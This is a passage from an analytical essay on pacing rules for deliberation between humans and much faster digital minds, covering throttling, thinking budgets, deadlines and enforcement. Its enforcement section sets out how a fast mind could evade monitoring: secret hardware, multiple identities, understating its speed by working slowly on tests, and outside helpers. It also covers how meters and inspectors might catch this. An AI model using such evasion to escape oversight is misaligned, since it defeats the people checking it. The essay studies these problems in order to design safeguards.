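The value of long thinking also depends on the subject. Tillman expects it to help most where partial progress is easy to recognize, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. Moral progress is much harder to recognize. A commenter on the essay *For A Deep Reflection* worried that long reasoning accumulates mistakes unless people test it against the world. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-step argument would have a 37% chance of containing no mistakes, and a 1,000-step argument would have almost no chance. C could spend its extra time checking for errors, but it might miss those caused by its own blind spots.

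Finally, A could read only about 1.15 million words in ten days, reading eight hours a day. In that time, C could write 720 million words if it typed at a normal human pace in subjective time and never rested. A could read less than 0.2% of them. If the group accepts only conclusions that A understands, most of C's extra thinking can help only by improving the small part that A reads.

### When delay is costly

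A throttled C could still do 10,000 days of thinking if the discussion lasted 27 years. When a group has no deadline, throttling slows its thinking but doesn't reduce how much it can do, so the loss depends on how much harm the delay would cause.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second's delay in settling our region of the universe loses about 10²⁹ potential human lives, most of them simulated on computers. Even counting only biological humans, he put the loss at more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

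Even so, Bostrom concluded that people who value all possible future lives equally should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would use up only 1% of a billion-year future, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth at least that long a wait. His definition of existential risk covers anything that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential, which could include a terrible moral choice. By the same arithmetic, extending a discussion by 27 years would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a choice by more than about one in 37 million.

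MacAskill reasons similarly. In one of the interviews that MichaelA collected, he says that even a delay of a million years is "just very little time indeed". If so, a long reflection could throttle C without losing much.

The calculation changes for people alive now, because they may die before they see any benefit. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people should give more weight to speed. He returned to this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), pointing out that about 170,000 people die every day and that a successful launch might have saved many of them.

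His model compares the risk of dying while waiting with the risk that the launch goes wrong. The best wait is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. It is shorter when safety improves very fast, because the launch is soon safe enough, or when safety hardly improves, because waiting achieves little. Deliberation could work similarly. A pacing rule that slowed C's search for mistakes might make the group wait longer, or it might make waiting so unproductive that the group decided with more mistakes still in the plan.

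Throttling would also waste more if, as MacAskill later suggested, superintelligence could make the reflection short. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI might eventually help people make more progress in a few years than they could alone in 1,000, which would be much harder if AI ran at a human pace. But fast minds may not shorten every part of the process. Stefan Torges's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), also published by Forethought, has the subtitle "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." If people need to live with a new value for years before they can tell whether they endorse it, C's speed won't shorten that time.

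A long reflection could also have costs that Bostrom's arithmetic omits. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Hanson objects that preventing irreversible change for centuries would require something like a world government. People might get used to a static society, and the reflection might last forever if a small group could veto ending it.

Under an immediate threat, even a short delay can be too long. Suppose a group faces a 1% chance of catastrophe each day until it acts. Over a ten-day discussion, the risk adds up to almost 10%. If C instead decided alone after ten subjective days of thought, which would take it 14 minutes, the risk would be about 0.01%. The discussion would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of an equally disastrous mistake by nearly ten percentage points. A might improve the decision that much if C had misunderstood what people wanted, but probably not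 if the question were purely technical.

### An experiment on thinking time

Researchers could test some of these claims with existing models. They could put one AI model in each of many small groups of people and give each group two hours to answer a difficult question. The groups would differ only in how much the model could think before each message, from 1,000 tokens to a million. The model's messages would have the same maximum length and arrive after the same delay in every group, so that people could not tell how much thinking had gone into them.

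In half the groups, the model would try to help people find the right answer. In the others, it would argue for an answer the researchers knew was wrong. If extra thinking made the helpful models much more useful and the misleading ones only slightly more persuasive, the case for leaving speeds alone would be strong. If extra thinking mostly helped the misleading models win people over, the case for throttling or budgets would be stronger. If neither usefulness nor persuasiveness changed much beyond 10,000 tokens, the idle capacity would matter little.

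A second set of groups could test the alternatives to pacing rules. The misleading model would always get a million tokens, but some of the people would get an extra day to review its arguments, a veto, or both. If those people rejected the wrong answer as often as people who faced a model with only 1,000 tokens, they would not need to slow the model down.

Moral questions would be harder to test because researchers have no agreed answers to check decisions against. They could return to participants a month later, show them the best objections to their decision, and ask whether they still agreed with it. That would measure whether the agreement lasted, though people can stand by a mistake for a long time.

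## Incentives to evade pacing rules, and enforcement

A rule that leaves thinking capacity idle gives participants a reason to use it secretly. If the budget for a ten-day discussion is ten subjective days, A can't exceed it, because A can't think any faster, but C could secretly do 1,000 times as much thinking as the rule allows.

### A compliance game

Suppose C is arguing about settling other stars with D, another digital mind with a speed ratio of 1,000. Both have agreed to a ten-day budget. Each can comply or secretly think at full speed throughout. The numbers below are invented for illustration:

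- Winning the argument is worth 100 points.
- If both comply or both cheat, each has a 50% chance of winning.
- If only one cheats, every tenfold increase in its thinking raises its chance by 15 percentage points. A thousandfold increase therefore raises it to 95%.
- A cheater spends 5 points on hidden hardware.

The table shows the points each can expect, with C's first.

| | D complies | D cheats |
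|---|---|---|
| C complies | 50, 50 | 5, 90 |
| C cheats | 90, 5 | 45, 45 |

C does best by cheating while D complies. C gains 40 points by cheating whether or not D cheats, and D is in the same position. If both cheat for this reason, they get 45 points each instead of the 50 each they would get if both complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A mind gains more from cheating when it is faster and when winning is worth more. If both minds had a ratio of 30 and one of them cheated, its chance of winning would rise only to 72%, and it would gain 17 points. If winning were worth 1,000 points, C would gain 445 points by cheating.

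A penalty removes the incentive to cheat if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the gain from cheating. The last three columns show how large the penalty must be.

| Speed ratio | Value of winning | Gain from cheating | 50% chance of detection | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 17 | 34 | 170 | 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 80 | 400 | 4,000 |
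| 1,000 | 1,000 | 445 | 890 | 4,450 | 44,500 |

If D complied and the only penalty for cheating were losing the argument, C would do better by complying only if the chance of detection were above 42%. False alarms raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. If the group caught 10% of cheaters but also wrongly accused 1% of honest participants, the penalty would have to rise from 400 to about 444 points, and an honest participant would lose more than 4 points per discussion on average.

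Large penalties may not be available. A group that meets often can exclude cheaters from later discussions, but after an irreversible decision there may be no later discussions. Bostrom and Shulman also note that the threat of personal punishment may not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. They suggest that sanctions might have to target the group's goals or the minds' creators instead. In C's case, the others could throw out every argument C had submitted, but they would lose the sound ones too.

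### Four ways around the rules

A participant can use extra identities to evade every pacing rule. Under a limit of 500 words a day per identity, C could post 25,000 words through 50 accounts, and A would need an hour and three-quarters to read them. With 1,000 accounts, C could still spend a full subjective day on each account's daily message, making it look as though 1,000 participants agreed. Extra identities also get extra turns in synchronized rounds. If the operator throttled each of 1,000 identities to a ratio of 1, together they could do as much thinking as C at full speed.

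A mind can evade throttling and budgets by thinking before the clock starts. If the group announced its question ten days early, C could fit in 27 years' worth of thinking. The operator could start the meter at the announcement, but that would help only with unexpected questions, and people have long discussed whether to settle other stars. Rounds and caps allow unlimited preparation, so under those rules C would have no limit on preparation to evade.

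C could also stay within its budget by having others think on its behalf. For example, D, who is not taking part, could do 10,000 days of research and send C a two-page summary. A could do the same with an AI assistant. Throttling and budgets would therefore have to apply to outside helpers too. Helpers could also get around a cap or a limit of one contribution per round by posting in their own names, much as co-authors could divide their submissions among themselves to get around arXiv's cap.

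A mind can get around both throttling and budgets by understating its speed. If C's true ratio is 1,000 but it claims 100, the operator would allow it 2 hours 24 minutes of wall-clock time for a ten-day budget, and C would get 100 days of thinking. A throttle that slowed C a hundredfold would leave it with a ratio of 10. C could make its claim believable by working slowly on any test problems. If the rule measured only average speed, C might not need to lie, because it could think in fast bursts and keep its average low, as AlphaStar did with its actions in StarCraft.

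### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, shows what can happen when limits are weak. A person sets up an agent with the site's instruction files, and the agent visits regularly to read, post and comment.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) collected 405,707 comments from roughly the first ten days of Moltbook. Four accounts, 0.02% of users, wrote 32.4% of them. Of these accounts' 118,455 dated comments, 118,199 appeared on 5 February. When more than one of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script. But their comments were more varied than a typical account's, so there may have been several operators, or one who used many prompts.

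Sources disagree about which limits applied at the time. Li writes that the site had no rate limits. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found several changes that bear on pacing:

| Date in 2026 | Change in the files | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
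| 8 February | At most 3 posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours | New agents' first-day activity fell by 88%, but their posts fell by only 6% |
| 25 February | Agents must solve a math puzzle before a post becomes visible | Posts per day rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | Agents should not post just because it has been a while | Posts per day fell by 48% |

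The two descriptions can both be true if Moltbook published the comment limit but did not enforce it. On 5 February the limit allowed the four accounts a total of 400 comments, and they wrote nearly 300 times that many. The flood is therefore a better example of an unenforced limit than of multiplied identities.

The four accounts' share of comments then fell to 0.5%. In the abstract, Li attributes the drop to "platform intervention", but the paper does not identify the intervention. The limits on new agents can't have caused the drop, because the four accounts had practically stopped commenting before 8 February. Li also collected only a selection of comments after 5 February, so the two shares are hard to compare. Meanwhile, other accounts were also flooding the site, and one posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours.

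The results from Zerhoudi and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that hard limits work and mere guidance does not. The researchers suggest that an influx of agents hid any effect of the January limit. When the limits on new agents took effect, the whole site was also shifting from comments to posts, which may explain part of the 88% fall. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, above the limit of three, so enforcement was probably incomplete. Moltbook also relaxed its advice on following other agents when it introduced the puzzles, so the effect of the puzzles is hard to isolate.

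A puzzle that only an AI can easily solve does not show whether an account's owner controls a hundred others. *When Agents Talk* (2026) dates this kind of check to early February, so Moltbook may have used it before adding it to the files. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account that averaged a comment every two and a half minutes over eleven days. Moltbook briefly suspended it for failing a verification test, then reinstated it.

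Other users did not stop the flooding either. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that posts about cryptocurrency, many of them from coordinated accounts, received 64% lower scores than other posts but 35% more comments.

Very heavy posting continued into the spring. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) reports that one account made 6,384 posts between 19 April and 3 May, about one every 3.4 minutes, while the median author made seven. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that flooded threads made up 0.8% of posts over Moltbook's first eight months but held about half of the comments the researchers had stored.

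Nobody knows how many people were behind the agents. De Marzo and colleagues cite the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents were linked to only one, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the accounts in the study had no description and only the default picture.

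### What Moltbook can show about more capable minds

People were directly involved in much of this activity. For example, *When Agents Talk* identifies two apparent spam campaigns that people ran by script, which produced 7,179 posts on 31 January. Li tried to measure human involvement across the site by checking how regularly each account posted, since agents left alone visit on a schedule. Only 18% of accounts had posted often enough to classify. Of those, 15% looked autonomous and 55% looked human-influenced. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, but the paper is inconsistent about which group came back first.

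Moltbook therefore shows that people will flood a forum with weak limits even when little is at stake, but not that AI agents would evade a pacing rule on their own initiative. The fall in posting after the March instruction suggests that many agents simply followed the instructions in the files, although the data cover only four days after the change.

More capable minds with something to win might behave differently. They could also hide better, for instance by avoiding patterns as regular as a 12-second gap. But they might be more honest than the people who ran the spam accounts.

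### Proving that participants are distinct

Anyone can see when participants post and how much they write, so the hard part of enforcing rounds and caps is discovering whether two accounts belong to the same participant. The clerk could require everyone to use a legal identity, which would make extra accounts harder to open. But this might silence people with unpopular views, and the long reflection needs many different views.

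A group can limit contributions without identifying the contributors. *TrollThrottle* (Esiyok, Hanzlik and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that caps how many comments a person may post across all participating websites, whatever nicknames they use. It combines a public ledger with direct anonymous attestation, a cryptographic method that lets people prove they hold a valid credential without revealing who they are. Esiyok and colleagues adapted the system to Reddit and estimated the cost of running it for the site's 4.9 million comments a day.

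Such a system still needs someone to make sure that each participant gets only one credential. C could pay people for the use of theirs, or it could copy itself. Copies that all used C's credential would share one cap, but each might reasonably claim its own credential because, unlike a fake account, it would be a separate mind.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. They also suggest that closely related AI instances might share collective rights and responsibilities. The clerk could apply this idea by giving C and all its copies a single cap, though this would be less fair to copies that had come to disagree with C.

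### Metering hardware

To enforce throttling, the operator could put a meter on C's hardware that reported only the number of processor steps per second. The meter would reveal little about C's thoughts, but it would not detect a secret second machine or research that D did on C's behalf. To rule these out, someone would have to monitor every computer that could run a digital mind.

Bostrom and Shulman accept that society may need to monitor privately owned computers, partly because someone could secretly imprison or abuse a digital mind inside one. They do not propose monitoring computers to make a debate fairer, and that purpose alone would hardly justify it. But if the monitoring already existed for more serious reasons, adding a speed check might reduce privacy only a little further.

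The burden would also be one-sided, since nobody could meter A's brain. A thinks slowly, so this matters little, but the group would still need to monitor A's AI assistants.

### An inspector that forgets

A budget that covers only one question is harder to enforce, because a meter can measure only how much C has thought. Somebody would have to examine C's thoughts to find out what they were about.

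Bostrom and Shulman describe a way to search private hardware without exposing legitimate secrets. A digital mind with full access would inspect the hardware, report whether it had found criminal activity, and then discard its memories of the search. The inspector's source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked. The same kind of inspector could examine C's thoughts and report only whether C had kept to its budget.

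A single verdict reveals very little about C, but the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the group would have to fix the questions in advance. C might also find it hard to appeal, since the inspector would have forgotten its reasons for the verdict. A second inspector could repeat the search if someone kept a sealed copy of C's thoughts, but a thief could steal the copy.

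Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access. If C read about the history of colonies for pleasure, the inspector would have to decide whether that counted as thinking about settling other stars. C might also encrypt its thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman expect that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. The group could deduct from C's budget any computation the inspector could not read, but this would penalize people and digital minds with good reasons for secrecy.

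A would also need to trust the inspector. If C built it, C might hide a flaw that A could not find. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AIs that would enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. They suggest that the less savvy party could design the bot and the more savvy one could inspect it. Here, A would design the inspector and C would check it. This would work only if A could design an inspector capable enough to understand C.

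### Which rules are easiest to enforce

The rules below run from the easiest to monitor to the hardest.

| Rule | What someone must monitor | Main risk to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronized rounds | When each participant posts, and whether participants are distinct | Loss of anonymity |
| Contribution caps | How much each participant posts, and whether participants are distinct | Loss of anonymity |
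| Throttling | The speed of every machine that might think for a participant | Surveillance of private computers |
| Subjective-time budget for one question | What each digital mind thinks about, and for how long | Surveillance of private thought |

Rounds and caps are similarly hard to enforce, since both mainly concern public speech. A budget for C's thinking on all subjects would need only meters and would be about as hard to enforce as throttling.

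Defenders of throttling and budgets can reply that imperfect enforcement may still narrow the gap. If C evaded a throttle but could average only ten times A's speed without getting caught, A would face a tenfold disadvantage instead of a thousandfold one.

Large violations should also be easier to detect. Suppose an inspector visits C at 100 random moments during the ten days and always recognizes cheating in progress. C could double its ten-day budget with about 14 minutes of secret thinking, and would have about a 10% chance of being caught. Getting ten times its budget would take 2 hours 10 minutes, and the chance would rise to about 60%. If C cheated throughout, the first visit would catch it. In the game with D, doubling its thinking would be worth less to C than the hidden hardware would cost.

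But partial enforcement can also give a dishonest mind more influence than it would have with no rule. Suppose ten digital minds each have a ratio of 1,000. With no rule, each does a tenth of their combined thinking. If nine obey a throttle and the tenth secretly keeps running at full speed, the cheater does 99% of the thinking, and none of the others can think fast enough to check its arguments. Someone who openly exceeds a word limit does less damage, because everyone can see the extra messages and ignore them.

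## Whose clock should set the deadlines

Even if everybody obeyed the rules, somebody would still have to choose the deadlines. Rounds need a closing time and a reading period, and a cap of 1,500 words has to apply over a set period. Throttling everyone to a ratio of 1 makes the human pace the standard. A budget of ten subjective days is little use to A if the discussion closes after five. A group that leaves speeds alone still has to decide how long A may take to review C's conclusions.

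Any such period is far longer for some participants than for others. Suppose the group allows one day for reading. The table shows how much subjective time each participant gets if that day is measured by A's, B's or C's clock.

| Whose day | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's (24 hours) | 1 day | 30 days | 1,000 days |
| B's (48 minutes) | 48 minutes | 1 day | about 33 days |
| C's (86 seconds) | 86 seconds | 43 minutes | 1 day |

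If A's clock sets the deadlines, C waits about 2.7 years for each reading period to end. If C's clock sets them, A has time to read about 350 words, less than one 500-word message.

### The human calendar

The simplest choice is to set deadlines in days and weeks as people experience them. C can slow down or stop, but A can't speed up, so A's clock is the only one of the three that every participant can follow.

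Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, give another reason to keep a human pace. They want AI to help large numbers of citizens deliberate, for example by translating and summarizing what others have written. But they argue that understanding other views, changing one's mind and reaching an accommodation "cannot be compressed" without losing what makes deliberation valuable. They think AI should help people get information faster without hurrying the deliberation itself.

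Enríquez and colleagues cite earlier research for this claim but do not test it, and they are writing about human citizens. If deliberation takes a certain amount of thinking, C can do that thinking in a thousandth of the time, so the claim shows only that A needs long deadlines. If it also takes a real exchange with A, then C has to wait too, because A replies at a human pace.

### The fast minds' complaint

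C could object that the human calendar makes it live for a very long time under decisions it can't change. A four-year term of office lasts 40 subjective years for a mind with a ratio of 10, and few people would accept a system that let them vote only once every 40 years. A long reflection of 10,000 years would last ten million subjective years for C. Mogensen's doubts about felt duration don't fully answer this complaint, because a mind with a ratio of 10 could go through a whole career under the same officeholder, however long the term felt.

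Extra votes for fast minds would not make the term any shorter. They would also let people buy votes by buying faster hardware.

A better reply is that C can pause and skip the wait. This works fairly well for a one-day reading period. C would fall 1,000 days behind any friends who kept running, but if all the fast participants paused together, they would at least not fall behind one another.

Pausing is a much weaker answer for a term of office. The official keeps making decisions while C is off, and C has to live with the results when it wakes. Until then, C can't work, monitor the official or organize an opposition, and it has to trust somebody to restart it on time.

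The group could reduce the problem by using the human calendar only for decisions that bind everyone. Minds like C could run their own affairs on their own clock and elect their own officials every day and a half, which is about four of their years. For shared offices, they could have the right to call for an early election a limited number of times.

### People who speak through devices

The human calendar also hides large differences in how fast people communicate. Some people with conditions such as cerebral palsy can't rely on their voices and talk through augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) devices, many of which speak aloud what the user types. *Telling tales*, a review of this technology, puts ordinary speech at 125 to 185 words a minute. Device users manage about 2 words a minute when they scan through letters, 8 to 10 when they select letters directly, and at most 12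 to 18 with shortcuts such as word prediction.

The slowest of these users therefore produce words 60 to 90 times more slowly than speakers do, a wider gap than the one between A and B. The comparison is limited because a slow device doesn't mean that its user thinks slowly, but it shows what happens to people who can't reply at the speed of the conversation. *AAC Device Users in the Workplace* (2020) cites earlier research which found that AAC users must often choose between replying late and not replying at all.

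Valencia, Pavel and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational Agency in Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, filmed four device users, who communicated at 2.65, 7.03, 8.94 and 22.24 words a minute, as each answered an experimenter's questions alongside a parent or a paid aide. The slowest user twice typed a relevant answer and then erased it because the conversation had moved on while his mother was talking. Once she spoke for 1.8 minutes. Another time, she gave up trying to remember the name of an old device, and he supplied it nearly two minutes after she had changed the subject.

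The two users who came with paid aides had no such trouble. Their aides explained less, which suggests that it helps when faster speakers hold back. But one of these users also had the fastest device, and both devices spoke while their users were still typing, so other people could hear that an answer was coming.

*The effect of pause time upon the communicative interactions of young people* (Mathis) gives more direct evidence that waiting helps. In this experiment, eight AAC users aged 8 to 20 read a storybook with an examiner, who gave them 27 chances to speak. The examiner waited 2, 10 or 45 seconds for a reply to begin before moving on, and let participants finish any reply they had started. With longer waits, the participants replied more often and at greater length. They did not become more assertive, so extra time may help people answer questions without helping them direct the conversation.

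The examiner's rule would also suit a group with digital minds. A could have one day to announce an objection and another week to write it. Most days nobody would object, and the group could move on without waiting the extra week.

### Should the clock bend to the person?

Disability scholars have argued that schedules should adapt to people. *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (Weinberg, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to conversation. Its lead author has used an AAC device for 13 years. Drawing on a workshop with four device users and interviews with four speech-language pathologists, the paper calls for "mutual adaptation" and warns against technology that forces speakers' habits on device users. It also cites research in which people thought device users less capable when their replies lagged behind the conversation. C might likewise think A less capable because A replies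 slowly.

The argument applies to A quite well. C can wait but A can't think faster, just as a speaker can wait but a device user can't type much faster. The main difference is how long the wait lasts for the one waiting. Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, interviewed nine adults who use AAC devices, some of whom took up to seven minutes to answer a question. If A took seven minutes, C would wait almost five subjective days. Waiting seven minutes is a reasonable courtesy, but five days is a lot to ask for every answer, unless C can pause.

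Mutual adaptation would also require effort from A. To keep up, the people Beneteau and colleagues interviewed study agendas, store phrases in advance and send emails after the meeting, sometimes because the host ended it while they were still typing. A could also prepare from an agenda and let an AI assistant handle routine questions. But A can't prepare for everything. One interviewee asked how he could know in advance what other people would say to him.

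A group can use different clocks for different tasks. *Making my voice and owning its future*, by Preece, Sullivan and colleagues, describes how four researchers wrote a paper together. One of them, Preece, used AAC and did not read. For passages in Preece's own voice, they worked in sections of about 100 words, reading them together and rewriting them until he was satisfied. Two of the others drafted the rest, which the group then read aloud and edited. Similarly, B and C could draft background reports at their own speed, while the group went at A's pace on any statement that A had to endorse.

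Setting deadlines by the slowest participant, unlike using a fixed human calendar, could let someone block a decision by bringing in an emulation that runs at a thousandth of human speed. If the emulation needed a subjective day to read each round, A would wait 2.7 years per round and have the same complaint as C. The group could prevent this by adjusting deadlines only for limits that a participant can't remove. The speed of A's brain or of a device user's typing would qualify, but the speed of an emulation that could move to faster hardware would not. If the emulation couldn't afford the hardware, the group could pay for it.

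### A middle speed

The group could compromise by using B's clock. A would get 48 minutes instead of a day, and C would wait 33 days instead of 1,000. Each would be about 30 times worse off than on its own clock, so the burden would look evenly shared.

In practice the burden would fall mostly on A. C could pause for its 33 days, but A could not fit a day's thought into 48 minutes. Each day would have 30 reading periods, and A would sleep through ten of them.

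The middle speed also depends on who takes part. B's speed is the median in a group of three, but if C brought in two copies of itself, the median would become C's speed. Setting deadlines by the middle speed makes most sense if A sends an AI representative that can keep up with B, and A checks the representative's work once a day.

### Deadlines set by events

Sometimes outside events set the deadline, such as when a disease is spreading or a rival is about to act. Such a deadline has the advantage that nobody in the group chose it to suit themselves, and missing it can do serious harm.

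In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) show how deadlines like this might affect human decisions by imagining all the scientific, technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

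This version speeds up people along with everything else. To change only the time people have to think, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century at its normal length, but with everyone awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have much less time to understand each new development, and would be more likely to make a terrible mistake. The gap in this example is tenfold. The gap between A and C is a thousandfold, so by the same arithmetic A would be awake for one minute a day.

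Rigid human schedules can also do harm in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that US regulators held a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, a period that would be 41 years for C.

Letting events set the deadline favors the fastest participants most. In a 31-hour crisis, C would have about three and a half years to think, while A would have 31 hours, including any sleep. Participants could also create an emergency on purpose. If C wanted to settle other stars, its allies could start building ships in secret and then announce that the group had a week to decide who would control them.

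A group could agree on an emergency clock in advance. The group might let C take temporary steps within minutes, such as closing a port, that would lapse after 30 days unless A agreed to extend them. It could also decide that an event caused by a participant doesn't justify shortening a deadline, although it might be hard to prove who was responsible. Neither measure would help if the only useful response were permanent.

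### Stopping when views stop changing

The last option is to set no deadline and stop when nobody is changing their mind. Difficult questions would then get more time than easy ones, and nobody would have to guess how long each would take.

*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) used a rule like this in a simulation based on the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a defendant. Twelve AI agents played the jurors and voted after every twelve turns. The discussion ended when they were unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no change, which the software recorded as a hung jury. It could last at most 150 turns.

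Seventeen of the 18 juries were hung, and all the discussions ended after 36 to 84 turns. Ersoz regards the hung juries as real deadlocks, because the agents still had turns left. But an agent may stop changing its vote without having thought the question through. GPT-4o juries changed an average of one vote or fewer per discussion, even when told to keep an open mind. The same instructions raised the average from two changes to six in Llama-4-Scout juries, though these juries still never agreed. The results are weak evidence about C, because each combination of model and instructions had only three juries and the models were already old in 2026. But they show that the rule can end a discussion because the participants are stubborn.

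These jurors had no reason to exploit the rule, but a participant with something to gain might. Suppose A, B and C vote once a week on whether to settle other stars, they need to be unanimous to go, and the discussion ends after three votes without a change. A holdout could exploit this in two ways:

- If C opposes settlement, it can simply vote no every time. Once A and B have made up their minds, the discussion ends three weeks later with no decision, and nobody goes.
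- If C benefits from delay, it can change its vote every third week and change it back three weeks later. The count never reaches three, so the discussion never ends.

The group could stop the second trick by letting each participant restart the count only once. The discussion could then last at most twelve weeks after the opening vote. But someone who honestly changed their mind twice would get no extra time for the second change. The first trick is harder to prevent, because a dishonest holdout votes like an honest dissenter.

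The rule also needs a clock, because somebody has to decide how far apart the votes are. If C could call a vote once per subjective day, three votes would take just over four minutes, and the discussion might end while A was still reading the first message.

### Who sets the clock, and who may change it

A group can't settle its pacing rules by deliberating first, because that deliberation would need deadlines too. The human calendar is the best starting point, since it excludes nobody. The participants could then agree on a faster schedule for particular questions.

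Whoever controls the clock has a great deal of power. In Schroeder's *Lockstep*, a single family controls when whole worlds sleep and wake. A simple majority vote would be little safer if C could copy itself, and requiring everyone's consent would let A keep a slow clock forever. The group might instead require a majority of the humans and a majority of the digital minds. Each side could still block a change, but no single member could do so on a side with three or more members.

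The clock should be open to revision, because nobody knows yet which deadlines work. Any change should apply only to later questions, since a participant who is losing an argument may try to change the deadline. The group should also vote on a new clock under the old clock's deadlines. Otherwise C could propose cutting the reading period from a day to a minute, and close the vote a minute later. Changes could also expire after a year unless the group renewed them, so that A wouldn't permanently lose time it gave up by mistake.

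### What evidence would help

Even before emulations exist, researchers could test whether deliberation can be compressed into less calendar time. They could give several groups the same question, materials and 20 hours of discussion, but spread the hours over a weekend for some groups, a month for others and six months for the rest. They could then compare the groups using existing measures that Enríquez and colleagues list, which cover what people learn, how their opinions change and how coherent their preferences become. If the weekend groups did as well as the others, and still held the same views a year later, much shorter human deadlines would be reasonable. If the six-month groups did much better, C would have a weaker case for hurrying A.

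A second experiment could put an AI model in each group and vary how much time people get to answer it. *It's Complicated* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI features for AAC devices, recommends measuring how long users take to respond and how often they succeed in getting a turn, and interviewing the people they talk to. Researchers could use the same measures here and count the objections that people started writing but abandoned because the discussion had moved on. If that number stopped falling once people had three days to reply, a week would be longer than they needed. The researchers should include people who use AAC devices, since a deadline that suits the average participant may still shut them out.

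The burden on fast minds is much harder to measure. Researchers can't learn from today's models what an emulation would lose by pausing for years at a time. If emulations ever exist, researchers could ask some of them to try pauses of increasing length, then check how well they kept up their work and friendships afterwards. If long pauses did little harm, the human calendar would burden C much less than 2.7 years a day suggests. Serious harm would give the group a strong reason to shorten its deadlines or keep more of C's affairs off the shared clock.
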